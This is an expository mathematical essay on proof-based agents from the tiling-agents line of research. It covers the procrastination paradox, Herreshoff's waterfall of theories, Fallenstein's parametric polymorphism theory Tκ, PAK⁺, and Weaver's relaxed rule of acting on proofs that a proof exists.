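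A deadline can be given by a description instead of a numeral if the calculation that finds it really ends. "By the step whose number is the 1,000th prime" is as good as "by step 7,919", because T proves that the 1,000th prime is 7,919 and the numeral can then replace the description. A deadline equal to the length of the Goodstein sequence that starts at 4 is also safe in principle, although that number is enormous. A proof in T that the calculation ends is not enough, because "this calculation ends" is itself an eventuality claim.

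### What other goals require

Consistency alone is not enough for us to rely on T's proofs of eventuality claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a theory 1-consistent if it proves no false eventuality claim. This condition is weaker than ω-consistency, and it also lets us rely on proofs about some more complicated goals. Suppose a 1-consistent theory proves that every customer of the ticket machine eventually gets a ticket. Then, for each customer number, it proves that the customer with that number eventually gets a ticket. These are all eventuality claims, so they are true, and every customer does get a ticket.

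It does not cover "from some step on, nobody pulls the lever", but ω-consistency does. If this claim is false, then after every step, somebody pulls the lever at some later step. T can prove this for each step separately, by running the world until it happens. If T also proved that there is a step after which nobody pulls the lever, T would be ω-inconsistent.

| Kind of claim | Example | Enough to rule out a false proof |
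|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The registers are right by step 1,000 | T is consistent |
| Safety | Nobody ever pulls the lever | T is consistent |
| Eventuality | The machine stops | T is 1-consistent |
| An eventuality for every number | Every customer eventually gets a ticket | T is 1-consistent |
| From some step on, always | After some step, nobody ever pulls the lever | T is ω-consistent |

Even an ω-consistent theory can prove false claims of more complicated forms, as PA plus the axiom "PA is ω-inconsistent" does. The theories in the waterfall already fail at the third row, since each proves that a search for a contradiction in ZF will stop.

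Many goals are about doing well over an unlimited future. Fallenstein and Soares show how to turn one common kind into a safety claim, even though such goals may seem to belong near the bottom of the table. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and later rewards count for less. It tries to prove that a new action will earn at least as large a total as its fallback, the action it takes by default.

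Suppose the rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. The fallback earns a reward of 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards, so its total is 1/2. The new action earns a reward of 1 at steps 2 and 3 and nothing at any other step. After three steps it has 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the remaining weights add up to 1/8, so it could still reach 1/2. After four steps it still has 3/8 but could gain at most another 1/16, for a total of 7/16. This is less than 1/2, so a finite calculation has refuted the claim that the new action is at least as good as the fallback.

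If the rewards, the weights and the sum of the weights are all computable fractions, any false claim that one option is "at least as good" as another fails after finitely many steps. "At least as good" is therefore a safety claim, and a consistent theory never proves it when it is false. "Strictly better" is an eventuality claim, so a consistent theory might prove it when it is false. But the theory would then also prove "at least as good", which must be true, so the two totals must be exactly equal and the agent loses nothing by the mistake.

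### At every step, the goal or nothing

When T is sound, an observer can be sure that a proof-gated agent will produce either its goal or the null outcome. The agent that started M produced neither, because it took an action and M will never stop.

This guarantee survives in a consistent but false theory if the goal has a written-out deadline. It also survives for an agent that acts again and again. Suppose an agent refills a tank, and at each step it either does nothing or takes an action after proving that the tank will be full within 100 steps. Consider the claim:

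> For every step n, the agent does nothing at step n or the tank is full by step n + 100.

For each n, a finite run of the world settles whether the claim is true. If it failed at step 300, say, the agent would have acted on a proof that the tank would be full by step 400, but T could also disprove this by computation. So if T is consistent, the claim is true at every step. The observer does not need to know in advance what the agent will do.

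The claim is weaker if we replace "by step n + 100" with "at some later step". It then has the same form as the claim about the ticket machine, so T has to be 1-consistent. An agent that reasons in F could wire the tap to M, so that water flows only once M stops. The agent would have a proof that the tank will be full at some later step, but the tank would stay empty. Without a deadline, an agent can also fail by continually putting off a task, such as pressing a button.

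### When the theory is inconsistent

An inconsistent theory proves 0 = 1, so it also proves "0 = 1 or G". Since it proves that 0 is not 1 as well, it proves G. It therefore proves "the agent does b → G" for every action b and every goal G, including bounded and safety goals, so no row of the table applies.

Whether the agent is affected depends on its search bound N. Suppose the shortest contradiction in T takes n symbols and, for any available action b, deriving "the agent does b → G" from it takes at most c more. If N is at least n + c, the rule permits every available action. But the agent checks short proofs first, so it may still find a good proof before it reaches the contradiction. If its goal is to write two numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12, it may write 2 and 6 and stop, as it would with a sound theory.

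Consistent and inconsistent theories lead to different behaviour when there is no good proof to find. If the goal is a sum of 8 and a product of 17, an agent with a consistent theory finds no proof and leaves the registers alone. An agent with an inconsistent theory keeps searching until it finds a proof that uses the contradiction, then writes whatever pair of numbers that proof is about. It may well also have a proof that this pair misses the goal, but it only looks for proofs in favour of an action. A commenter on *tiling agents* made the same point about a design that uses a logic in which contradictions do not prove everything. That agent acts when it has a proof that its action achieves the goal, and nothing in the design makes it check whether the proof is contradictory.

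Bounded goals are still safe if T is inconsistent but its shortest contradiction is long enough. Suppose the agent searches proofs of up to N symbols and finds a false proof that an action meets a deadline. Suppose also that T can refute that conclusion in r symbols by computing what the world does. The two proofs together make a contradiction at most slightly longer than N + r symbols, so if T has no contradiction that short, the agent cannot find the false proof. For example, if N is one million and r is 200,000, it is enough that T has no contradiction of up to about 1.2 million symbols. A later deadline usually needs a longer refutation, so T must then be free of contradictions up to a greater length.

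Fallenstein and Soares consider an agent in which a suggester proposes an action with a proof, and a checker verifies the proof. The designers do not have to trust the suggester, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. If the theory is inconsistent, the suggester can supply a valid proof for any action, and the checker no longer restricts what the agent does.

A contradiction could even lead to a good result by accident, which is a problem for the Gödel machine because it must prove that rewriting itself is strictly better than leaving its program unchanged. It cannot prove that its own theory is consistent, so it cannot rule out that the unchanged program would find a contradiction and use it to approve the best possible policy. It therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better.

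## Why might the agent put off its goal for ever?

In Herreshoff's waterfall, each agent trusts the next one's proofs. Suppose the agents want somebody to press a button but don't care when. Each agent can prove that if it doesn't press the button, a later agent will, so none of them ever presses it. Yudkowsky described this problem, called the procrastination paradox, in a short report announced in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

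### A proof that it is safe to wait

Let G be "somebody presses the button at some step". Agent n acts at step n, reasons in the waterfall's theory Tₙ, and presses only if it cannot justify waiting:

```
agent n:
    search, up to a bound, for a proof in Tₙ of "agent n waits → G"
    if the search succeeds: wait
    otherwise: press
```

The search succeeds, because Tₙ has this short proof:

```
1. Agent n waits → agent n+1 presses or waits       the agents' programs
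2. Agent n+1 presses → G                            definition of G
3. Agent n+1 waits → Tₙ₊₁ proves
                     "agent n+1 waits → G"          agent n+1's program
4. Tₙ₊₁ proves "agent n+1 waits → G"
                     → (agent n+1 waits → G)        Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁
5. Agent n+1 waits → G                              from 3 and 4
6. Agent n waits → G                                from 1, 2 and 5
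```

Agent n therefore waits. Agent n+1 finds the same proof about agent n+2, and so on forever. Each agent can also compute that it waits, so each has a proof of G, but G is false.

The search bound has to grow slowly with n, because every proof mentions n. If the bound stayed at a million symbols, some agent's number would eventually be too long to fit in a proof. That agent would find no proof and would press the button, though perhaps only after so many steps that the count would have about 300,000 digits.

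The agent will put off pressing only if it also considers waiting before it considers pressing. The proof of "agent n presses → G" is only a line or two long, so an agent that searches for proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first it finds would press at once. But we can't rely on this when the task is long and complicated, because the proof that the agent's successor will do it may well be shorter than the proof that the agent's own method works.

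### The step that goes wrong

Line 4 is the only line that depends on trust. An agent that reasons in PA lacks that trust, so it can't complete the proof, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares make the same point about ordinary set theory, where the Löbian obstacle also stops an agent from procrastinating.

In their version, the agent's program and theory stay the same from one step to the next. Line 4 then requires the theory to prove that whatever it proves is true, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem. No consistent theory could make an unchanging agent wait. Such an agent makes the same choice at every step, so its theory proves "the agent waits now → nobody ever presses". If the theory also proved "the agent waits now → G", it would prove that the agent does not wait. But if the agent does wait, the theory can also prove that it waits, so the theory would be inconsistent.

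The waterfall avoids this contradiction because its agents are all different. T₀ can prove of each agent, such as agent 5, that it waits, but it can't combine these infinitely many results into a proof that they all wait. In every model of T₀, the agent that presses has a nonstandard number. This fits agent 0's false belief that some later agent won't trust its successor, since an agent without that trust can't use line 4.

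Line 4 requires trust only in eventuality claims, which are claims that something will eventually happen. Walsh reported an infinite sequence of theories with this kind of trust, in which every eventuality claim that a theory proves is true. Agents that use these theories can't all wait, because each would then have proved a false eventuality claim. At some point the proof must become too long for an agent's search bound, and that agent presses the button.

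### Deadlines and safety claims

Suppose somebody has to press the button by step 1,000. The last three agents then reason as follows:

- Agent 998 trusts agent 999 to press or to have a valid reason for waiting, so it waits.
- Agent 999 trusts agent 1,000 in the same way, so it waits too.
- Agent 1,000 has no successor that could still meet the deadline. If it found a proof that waiting achieves the goal, it would wait, and its theory could then compute that nobody had pressed in time. A consistent theory has no such proof, so agent 1,000 presses.

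The agents meet the goal at the last possible moment, provided that the deadline is a written-out number.

A goal stated as a safety claim also avoids endless delay, even when the task itself is endless. For example, the goal might be that ten steps in a row never pass without a press. If no agent ever waits, somebody presses at every step and the goal is met. If some agent waits, it has proved that waiting achieves the goal, and since a consistent theory proves only true safety claims, the goal is met too. But this goal differs from "somebody presses the button at some step", which is an eventuality claim and can't be reworded as a safety claim with the same meaning.

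### Making later success worth less

Another remedy is to discount later rewards. Suppose the first press earns a reward of 1, weighted as before by 1/2 at step 1, 1/4 at step 2 and so on. Pressing at step 1 is then worth 1/2, and waiting is worth at most 1/4. The agent may wait only if it proves that waiting is at least as good as pressing. A finite calculation refutes that claim, so an agent with a consistent theory cannot prove it and presses at step 1.

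Discounting later rewards is only guaranteed to stop the agent from waiting forever if rewards have an upper limit. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, but the agent must give up a fixed amount of utility per step to maintain it. Say the reservoir holds 10 units and the agent gives up 1 unit per step. Tapping it now yields 10, after one step 20 − 1 = 19, and after two steps 40 − 2 = 38. Waiting one more step is always better, so the agent maintains the reservoir forever and never taps it. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, the agent taps the reservoir at once. But if each step takes off only 10%, the reservoir grows faster than the discount reduces its value, and the agent still waits forever.

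Discounting also makes the agent care very little about the distant future. If each step counts half as much as the one before, everything after the tenth step counts for less than a thousandth of the total. If each step counts only 1% less than the one before, everything after the first thousand steps still counts for less than one part in 20,000. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* thought that discounting would probably solve the problem, but asked whether there is any length of time for which a wonderful civilisation could exist and then die out that would be almost as good as its lasting indefinitely. Every discounted sum of bounded rewards implies that there is such a length of time, so anyone who thinks there isn't can't accept this remedy.

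### Trusting the next theory only to be consistent

The consistency waterfall keeps the goal unchanged but weakens the trust. It uses Fallenstein's line of sound theories, in which Tₙ proves only that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. The proof uses an axiom with the condition "n does not code a contradiction in set theory". Fallenstein also gives a version with the condition "n does not code a contradiction in T₀", which makes T₀ refer to itself. PA can prove that if this T₀ were inconsistent, it would be equivalent to a theory in the sequence that starts with PA and adds, at each stage, the claim that the theory so far is consistent. Anyone who believes that all the theories in that sequence are consistent can therefore accept this version without relying on set theory.

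With the original button, Tₙ can't prove line 4, because "agent n+1 waits → G" is an eventuality claim, and a consistent theory can prove a false eventuality claim. Agent n might still correctly wait if it could compute that agent n+1 will press. But if agent n+1 searches at least as far as agent n, checking agent n+1's whole failed search normally takes a longer proof than agent n's bound allows. So agent 0 presses at once. Even if it didn't, the agents couldn't all wait, because the theories are sound. *Vingean Reflection* also reports that this design escapes the paradox, as does one in which the agent counts down an unspecified number of steps.

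Besides safety claims, the weaker trust is enough for goals with written-out deadlines and for discounted rewards, and it still lets an agent wait when waiting pays. With the same weights as before, suppose that a press at step 1 earns only 0.4 because the button is still warming up, while a first press at any later step earns 1. Pressing at step 1 is worth 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2, and pressing at step 2 is worth 1/4. Agent 1 can reason as follows:

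1. If I wait, agent 2 presses or waits.
2. If it presses, the total is 1/4.
3. If it waits, it has proved that waiting is worth at least as much as pressing at step 2, which is 1/4.
4. That is a safety claim, and agent 2's theory is consistent, so it is true.
5. Either way, waiting is worth at least 1/4, which is more than 0.2.

So agent 1 waits. Agent 2 can get 1/4 by pressing and at most 1/8 by waiting, so it presses.

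The weaker trust makes it harder to delegate a goal that has no deadline. Suppose agent 0 can't reach the button but can build agent 1, which can. Agent 0, reasoning in T₀, can't conclude from agent 1's proofs that somebody will eventually press the button. It would have to work out for itself what agent 1 will do, which trust was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Faulty reasoning or an unreasonable goal?

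The paradox doesn't depend on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares report that almost the same paradox affects a system by Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives another version. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program consults the oracle.

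Let the program Bₙ output 1 if agent n or any later agent presses. It can't run infinitely many agents, so it checks agent n and consults the oracle about Bₙ₊₁. Agent n must press if Bₙ₊₁ has a probability below 1 of outputting 1, and otherwise it may do as it likes. The oracle's answers must then satisfy the following argument:

1. Suppose Bₙ has a probability below 1 of outputting 1.
2. The same is true of Bₙ₊₁, because Bₙ outputs 1 at least as often as Bₙ₊₁ does.
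3. So agent n must press.
4. Bₙ then outputs 1 for certain, contrary to the assumption.

Every Bₙ therefore outputs 1 with certainty, but nothing requires any agent to press. If none does, B₀ outputs 1 because B₁ does, B₁ because B₂ does, and so on, so the oracle assigns probability 1 to a press that never happens.

One commenter on the post attributed the error to a chain of inferences with no base case. The agents would press the button in a finite universe, or if the first agent built in an ordering of successors that has to end. The descending tower of theories has such an ordering. An agent that reasons in PA(7) would leave the button to one that reasons in PA(6), and so on down to the agent that reasons in PA(0), which would press it.

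Another commenter asked whether putting off the action in this way could ever do harm in a finite setting. The commenter thought it unreasonable to expect correct answers to infinite decision problems, since so many ways of reasoning fail on them. Their best argument for taking the paradox seriously was that a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a formal model without this insight lacks some part of human reasoning.

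The objection is fair for the reservoir, where each comparison is correct and the agent waits forever because there is no best time to stop. But in the button case, any agent could meet the goal by pressing, and the agents fail to do so only because they have proved something false. The fault is in their reasoning, and it shows up because the goal is open-ended.

A distant deadline gives the finite example that the commenter asked for. If the deadline is step 10¹⁰⁰, agents that prefer waiting leave the button alone until the very end. This works only if their theory describes the world correctly until then. If the theory doesn't account for wear and the hardware fails at step 10⁵⁰, nobody presses the button, although agent 0 could have pressed it at the start. A comment on *Vingean Reflection* proposes a general requirement that, for every decision, some particular version of the agent must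 have done the verification itself. Agents with a distant deadline can meet this requirement and still wait far too long.

A related problem appeared earlier in work on communication between computers. In *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, Halpern and Moses (2018; preliminary version 1998) describe a sender that must get one bit to a receiver. Every message arrives exactly five rounds after it is sent. A sender that repeats the bit every round until it receives an acknowledgement sends it ten times, and one that stops when it knows the bit has arrived sends it five times. Sending it once should be enough, so a sensible rule seems to be "if you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit, do nothing; otherwise send it".

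No program can follow this rule. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the bit will arrive and so shouldn't send it, but if it is never going to send the bit, it should. The rule appeared in a draft of a book that both of them worked on, and they didn't notice the problem for several months. In their framework, whatever an agent knows is true, so the sender can't put off sending the bit because it falsely believes the bit will arrive. Agents in the waterfall can hold such a false belief, so they can follow their own rule, with a bad result.

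Changing the test to "if I do nothing, the bit will arrive" doesn't help when "if … then" has its usual logical meaning. If the sender is about to send, the first half is false, which makes the whole sentence true, as in the spurious proof about the $10 bill. Halpern and Moses therefore use a counterfactual. They judge what would happen if the sender did nothing by looking at the possible runs most like the actual one. If "most like" is defined suitably, the sender sends exactly one message.

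An agent whose goal is to have a button pressed could similarly ask whether somebody would press it even if neither the agent nor any of its successors did. Nobody would, so the agent would press it at once. But if it applied this test to every goal, it could never leave a task to a successor when only the agent and its successors can do it.

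## Can an agent prove its successor safe for an unspecified number of steps?

AI(7) cannot approve a copy of itself because PA(7) has no axiom stating that whatever PA(7) proves is true. In *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Fallenstein tried an agent whose level in the tower of theories is unspecified. It proves that its successor will be safe for K steps, without ever learning the value of K. Handing over uses one step, so the agent only needs the successor to be safe for K − 1 more. The successor runs the same program with the same symbol K, so it can hand over in the same way, and the sequence of successors never runs out of levels.

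Fallenstein called this the parametric polymorphism trick, after a feature of programming languages. A function that returns its input unchanged works on numbers, text and other functions, so one piece of code has a separate meaning for each type of input. Similarly, a proof about K stands for a proof about 0, a proof about 1, and so on. Researchers later renamed it model polymorphism, the name used in a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that MIRI (2015) announced.

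### Safe for K steps

In Fallenstein's game against Professor Quirrell, a program p is safe for n steps if no chain of at most n programs, starting with p and each accepting the next, ends with one that self-destructs. Every program is safe for 0 steps. A program is safe for 1 step if it never self-destructs, and for 2 steps if, in addition, no program it accepts ever self-destructs.

The agent's theory has an extra symbol K, which behaves like the name of a number that nobody has specified:

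> PAK consists of PA and, for every formula C without K, the axiom "if PA(K) proves C, then C".

```
AIK(p):
    look at the first N theorems of PAK
    if one of them is "p is safe for K steps": double down
    otherwise: take the winnings
```

To see why AIK should accept a copy of itself, suppose that K is 3:

1. AIK never self-destructs, since its code has no such instruction.
2. If AIK accepts p, then PAK proves "p is safe for K steps".
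3. Write 2 for K throughout that proof. The added axioms become "if PA(2) proves C, then C", which are axioms of PA(3). The result is a PA(3) proof that p is safe for 2 steps.
4. Since K is 3, PAK has the axiom "if PA(3) proves C, then C". So p is safe for 2 steps.
5. AIK's own move adds one step, so AIK is safe for 3 steps.

For a general K, step 3 would have K − 1 in place of K, and the conclusion would be that AIK is safe for K steps. This is what AIK looks for before it accepts a program.

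The argument is short and doesn't depend on how many theorems AIK checks, because it uses only the fact that AIK has a proof whenever it accepts a program. AIK can therefore accept an exact copy of itself or a version with a far larger search bound.

### Two gaps in the argument

Step 3 works for the number 2, which has a numeral, but in PAK the value of K is unknown, so "K − 1" is an expression rather than a numeral. PAK has a separate axiom for each written-out sentence, such as "p is safe for 2 steps" or "p is safe for 3 steps", and no single axiom covers whichever sentence matches the value of K − 1. Fallenstein noticed the problem when a reader questioned this part of the proof, and marked the post as faulty.

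The next day, in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012), Fallenstein replaced the tower with a single theory that refers to itself, which removed the need to turn K into a numeral. This version also had a gap. The agent needs to prove, for all programs p at once, that a proof that p is safe for K steps guarantees that p is safe for at least K − 1 steps. The new axioms still covered only one written-out sentence at a time, so they worked for any particular p but not for all p together. A third version closed the gap by letting C contain a variable. The same change would also repair PAK, but the self-referential theory is simpler.

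### The theory Tκ

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included the idea in their 2013 paper, with the Greek letter κ for K. Write C↓ for the formula C with κ − 1 in place of κ throughout. If C is "p is safe for κ steps", then C↓ is "p is safe for κ − 1 steps". The theory is:

> Tκ is PA, in a language with the extra symbol κ, plus the axiom "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves C, then C↓" for every formula C.

An agent that reasons in Tκ accepts p once it has proved that p is safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, the axiom then implies that p is safe for κ − 1 steps, so the agent itself is safe for κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can carry out this argument in Tκ, so it accepts a copy of itself.

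Tκ seems to come very close to the self-trust that Löb's theorem forbids. The sentence "0 = 1" does not contain κ, so replacing κ by κ − 1 leaves it unchanged. Tκ therefore has the axiom "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", which amounts to "κ = 0 or Tκ is consistent". If Tκ proved κ > 0, it would prove its own consistency and be inconsistent, but nothing in Tκ rules out κ = 0.

In fact, everything Tκ proves is true, whichever ordinary number κ stands for. The proof is by induction on that number:

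1. Let κ be 0. The condition κ > 0 is false, so every added axiom is true.
2. Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then so is everything that follows from them, which means every theorem of Tκ.
3. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose that Tκ proves C. By step 2, C is true when κ is n.
4. C↓ has κ − 1 wherever C has κ, and κ − 1 is now n. So C↓ is true.
5. The added axioms are therefore true when κ is n + 1 as well.

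Step 3 relies on "Tκ proves C" being a claim about the text of C, which it refers to by a code number. Whether Tκ proves C therefore doesn't depend on the value of κ. If we added the axiom κ = 12 to Tκ, the enlarged theory would prove that Tκ is consistent. This isn't a problem, because the axioms cover only proofs in Tκ, not proofs in the enlarged theory.

The soundness proof gives an outside observer a stronger guarantee than the agent has. Suppose the agent has proved that p is safe for κ steps. The observer can substitute any number for κ, so p is safe for every finite number of steps. If p were unsafe, some finite chain of programs, say 412 of them, would end in self-destruction, and p would not be safe for 412 steps. So p is safe with no limit on the number of steps. The agent can't draw this conclusion, because it would first have to prove that its own theory is sound.

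### Steps on a clock

Outside the game, the steps can be ticks of a clock. Suppose the goal is that nobody pulls a lever. At step t, an agent does b only if it has proved in Tκ that nobody will then pull the lever from step t up to and including step t + κ. An agent that finds no proof shuts down, which leaves the lever alone. At step 10, a parent considers building a child that will act at step 11:

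1. The parent checks directly that building the child does not pull the lever at step 10. If κ = 0, this is all it has to show.
2. If the child acts at step 11, it has a proof in Tκ that nobody will pull the lever up to step 11 + κ.
3. If κ > 0, the parent can accept this conclusion with κ − 1 in place of κ. So nobody will pull the lever up to step 11 + (κ − 1).
4. This is step 10 + κ, which is as far as the parent has to look.

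For example, if κ is 3, the parent needs the lever to be safe up to step 13. The child's proof covers step 14, and the parent trusts it only up to step 13, which is enough. The parent loses one step of trust, but the child starts one step later, so the two cancel out. If the child first acted at step 15, the parent would also have to check the steps in between, but it could then trust the child up to step 17 (14 + κ), further than it needs.

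An agent of this kind can therefore trust its future self without changing anything. *Vingean Reflection* counts this as an advantage over the waterfall, whose agents have to keep rewriting themselves. But it reports an objection from Yudkowsky, that the agent trusts later versions only because they are later. The agent still wants its successors to differ from itself, but only in the way that the passage of time already makes them differ.

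### Copies, notebooks and outside provers

This dependence on time matters when the agent meets a copy of itself that acts at the same moment. Suppose both face the same hard decision at step 10, and the agent sees the copy choose b. The copy has a proof that b is safe up to step 10 + κ, but the agent can accept this only up to step 9 + κ. That is one step less than the agent needs, so it has to work out the answer for itself.

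*Vingean Reflection* calls this the imitation problem. A commenter thought that the agent should not imitate the copy anyway. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to do b, the agent could reason that it only does safe things, conclude that b is safe and then do b, whatever b was. The post's author replied by restricting the problem to a copy that reaches its decision without imitating anybody. Then the danger disappears, but the agent repeats work needlessly.

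A similar problem arises with the agent's own records. Suppose the agent proves a difficult theorem C, but writes only C in a notebook, without the proof, because its memory is nearly full. When it reads the notebook later, it can infer that Tκ proves C, but it can't infer C. It would be in the same position if a separate machine that searches for proofs in Tκ reported that C was a theorem. If the notebook includes the whole proof, the agent can infer C, but only by checking the proof again.

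If C does not contain κ, the agent can still conclude "κ = 0 or C" from a bare report. This may be enough for a goal that reaches κ steps ahead, because when κ = 0 the goal concerns only the present step, which the agent can often check directly. It isn't enough for a goal such as having the right numbers in two registers by step 1,000, which is just as demanding when κ = 0, so the agent would have to find its own proof.

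### What κ means to the agent

Nate Soares explained in a comment on forum user Squark's 2014 post, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, that an agent using Fallenstein's method never discovers anything about κ. It can always build a successor of the same kind, and it can prove this. But it thinks it might turn out to be inconsistent after step κ. This possibility doesn't affect its goal, which covers only the first κ steps.

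It is strange for an agent to care about the world for κ steps and not at all after that, when it could not learn from any observation how large κ is. Its designers care about all the steps, and they put κ in the goal because a proof that works for an unspecified number of steps works for every number.

The trick works well for safety claims, because any failure happens after some finite number of steps. It is much less useful for completing tasks. If a task takes three steps and the goal is to finish it within κ steps, the agent can't prove that any action achieves the goal, because κ might be 0.

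Leaving κ out of the goal doesn't help if the agent has to rely on somebody else. Suppose the goal is that somebody presses a button at some step. If the agent waits and its successor later proves that the button will be pressed, the agent can conclude only "κ = 0 or somebody presses the button". It can't rule out κ = 0, so it presses the button at once. This is how the design escapes the procrastination paradox, but for the same reason, an agent that can't reach the button can't simply trust a successor to press it.

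Soares mentioned that Fallenstein had a more powerful version that uses ordinals. An agent using it can have the goal of getting something done eventually, and can wait some time before it has to choose a deadline. Soares said that some goals were still hard to express, for reasons closely related to the procrastination paradox. He wrote up an early form of this version as *Fallenstein's Monster*, a technical report that MIRI released in 2013.

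### The loss of mathematical strength

Another drawback is that these theories prove little ordinary mathematics. Fallenstein pointed out that if PAK proves a sentence that doesn't contain K, then PA(1) proves it too. Replacing K with 0 throughout the proof turns the added axioms into "if PA proves C, then C", which are axioms of PA(1), and leaves the conclusion unchanged. So although an agent that reasons in PAK can refer to PA(K), it has no more use of the higher theories than an agent that reasons in PA(1), the second-lowest level of the tower.

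Tκ is weaker still. Its added axioms have no effect when κ is 0, so its theorems that don't contain κ are just those of PA. An agent that reasons in Tκ would leave the ticket machine off, because PA can't prove that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0. Tκ does prove "κ = 0 or every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", but this isn't enough, because the goal is to give every customer a ticket even if κ is 0.

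The strength of Tκ depends on the value of κ. If we add the axiom κ = 3, it proves exactly the same sentences of ordinary arithmetic as PA(3). But a parent trusts its child's proofs only with κ − 1 in place of κ, so it credits the child with the strength of PA(2), the grandchild with that of PA(1) and the next generation with that of PA. To the parent, its descendants appear to lose strength just as AI(3)'s successors would, although every generation actually uses the same theory. Another of MIRI's 2013 reports is Fallenstein's note *Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism*.

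The designers can start from a stronger theory than PA. If they add κ and its axioms to set theory, the agent can use all of set theory, but trusting its successors still doesn't let it prove any new theorems of ordinary mathematics.

### A number larger than every ordinary number

PAK is weak because K could be 0. Fallenstein suggested ruling this out by adding the axioms K > 1, K > 2, K > 3 and so on without end. The resulting theory, PAK⁺, has no standard model, because no ordinary number is larger than all the others. In every model of PAK⁺, K is one of the extra elements.

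PAK⁺ is nevertheless consistent. A proof has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many of the new axioms. If the largest one it uses is K > 500, then every axiom in the proof is true when K is 501, and so is the conclusion. If the conclusion doesn't mention K, it is true regardless of K's value.

So PAK⁺ proves no false sentence of ordinary arithmetic. It is also much stronger than PAK. For any particular n, it proves that K is greater than n and so that PA(K) includes PA(n). It can therefore prove everything provable in any of PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on.

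Like PAK⁺, the waterfall's theory T₀ has no standard model, but T₀ also proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is false of the ordinary numbers. Fallenstein describes the waterfall's theories as consistent but unsound. In PAK⁺, only the symbol K, which the designers added, fails to fit the ordinary numbers, and every theorem that doesn't mention K is true of them.

If PAK⁺ proves that something will happen by step K, we can use the proof to find a specific number of steps within which it will happen. Suppose PAK⁺ proves "the agent does b → the valve opens by step K", and the largest new axiom in the proof is K > 500. The same argument shows that if the agent does b, the valve opens by step 501.

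PAK⁺ is ω-inconsistent, since it proves K > 0, K > 1, K > 2 and so on, but also proves that some number, K itself, is not less than K. ω-inconsistency alone therefore doesn't show that a theory with an added symbol like K makes false claims about real machines. That depends on whether the theory's false claims can be stated without the symbol.

With the stronger theory PAK⁺, the argument that AIK accepts itself no longer works as it stands. We can turn a PAK proof into a proof about any number n by replacing K with n, but this works for a PAK⁺ proof only if n is large enough to satisfy the new axioms in the proof. Since the parent doesn't know which proof its successor will use, it would need to know that K − 1 is large enough for any of them. For each particular number, PAK⁺ has an axiom that K is larger, but it can't have an axiom that K is larger than every number, since K would then be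 larger than itself. A commenter worried that the new axioms would make the theory contradictory, and Fallenstein explained that they don't because K can be replaced only with a large enough n. Fallenstein left open whether an agent based on PAK⁺ could accept itself by some other argument.

Adding κ > 1, κ > 2 and so on to Tκ leads to a similar choice. If the axioms still justify trusting only proofs in Tκ, the enlarged theory is consistent, but an agent that uses it can't use those axioms to trust a successor with the same theory. If we change the axioms to justify trusting proofs in the enlarged theory, that theory is inconsistent, because it proves κ > 0 and therefore its own consistency.

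Squark tried to give the agent the benefit of a large κ without adding these axioms to its theory. The agent looks for a proof of "if κ > n, then doing b achieves G" for some n, and may act on it once an oracle has confirmed that κ > n. The oracle in fact confirms this for every n, but the agent believes that κ is an ordinary finite number and that the oracle will eventually answer no, so it expects the line of successors to end. The goal doesn't have to stop after κ steps, and Squark thought the agents would keep their mathematical strength.

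But Squark conceded that these agents are vulnerable to the procrastination paradox, unless any failure of the goal would show up after finitely many steps. Soares at first thought the scheme reduced to Fallenstein's original one, and later wrote that he hadn't had time to examine it properly. Squark also tried to correct the agent's belief that its line of successors would end, by letting κ be an ordinal instead of a finite number. This failed because the proof needs κ − 1, and some ordinals, such as ω, have no ordinal immediately before them.

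## Can the rule for acting, or the logic, be changed instead?

The waterfall and the κ method keep the rule "act only on a proof" and change the theory in which the agent looks for proofs. We could instead keep the theory T and relax the rule. Someone who trusts T usually accepts a proof that a proof exists as readily as the proof itself, so perhaps the agent should too.

### Acting on a proof that a proof exists

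The MIRI interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* gives the example of an agent that wants to build a spaceship but must first prove that the ship won't blow up. The proof is tedious, so the agent writes a program to fill in the details, and the program reports success. The agent has verified that the program works, so it knows that a proof exists. But because of Löb's theorem, it can't conclude that the ship is safe. It has to check the proof line by line, although it already knows that every line will be correct.

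Let A be the sentence "the agent does b → G". Weaver's simplest remedy is to let the agent do b once it has proved A, or □A, or □□A, and so on. The agent still can't infer A from □A, so this doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem. *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post from a MIRI workshop, explains how such an agent could use a lemma L that a nearby theorem prover displays, if it has itself proved L → A:

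1. The prover displays only what it has proved in T, so □L.
2. The agent has a proof of L → A, so □(L → A).
3. By distribution, □A, and the agent may act.

If T is sound, the relaxed rule allows no new actions in principle. Whenever T proves □A, a proof of A exists, and an agent with enough time would find it. 1-consistency of T is enough for this step, because □A means that a search for a proof of A will eventually succeed.

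But under the relaxed rule, ordinary consistency no longer guarantees that the agent meets its goal, even when the goal has a written-out deadline. The theory F, which adds "PA is inconsistent" to PA, proves its own inconsistency, so it proves □A for every A. An agent that reasons in F and follows the strict rule writes only pairs of numbers with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. Under the relaxed rule, it may write 3 and 5. F can refute 3 × 5 = 12 by calculation, but no calculation in F refutes the claim that a proof of it exists.

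### Weaver's four puzzles

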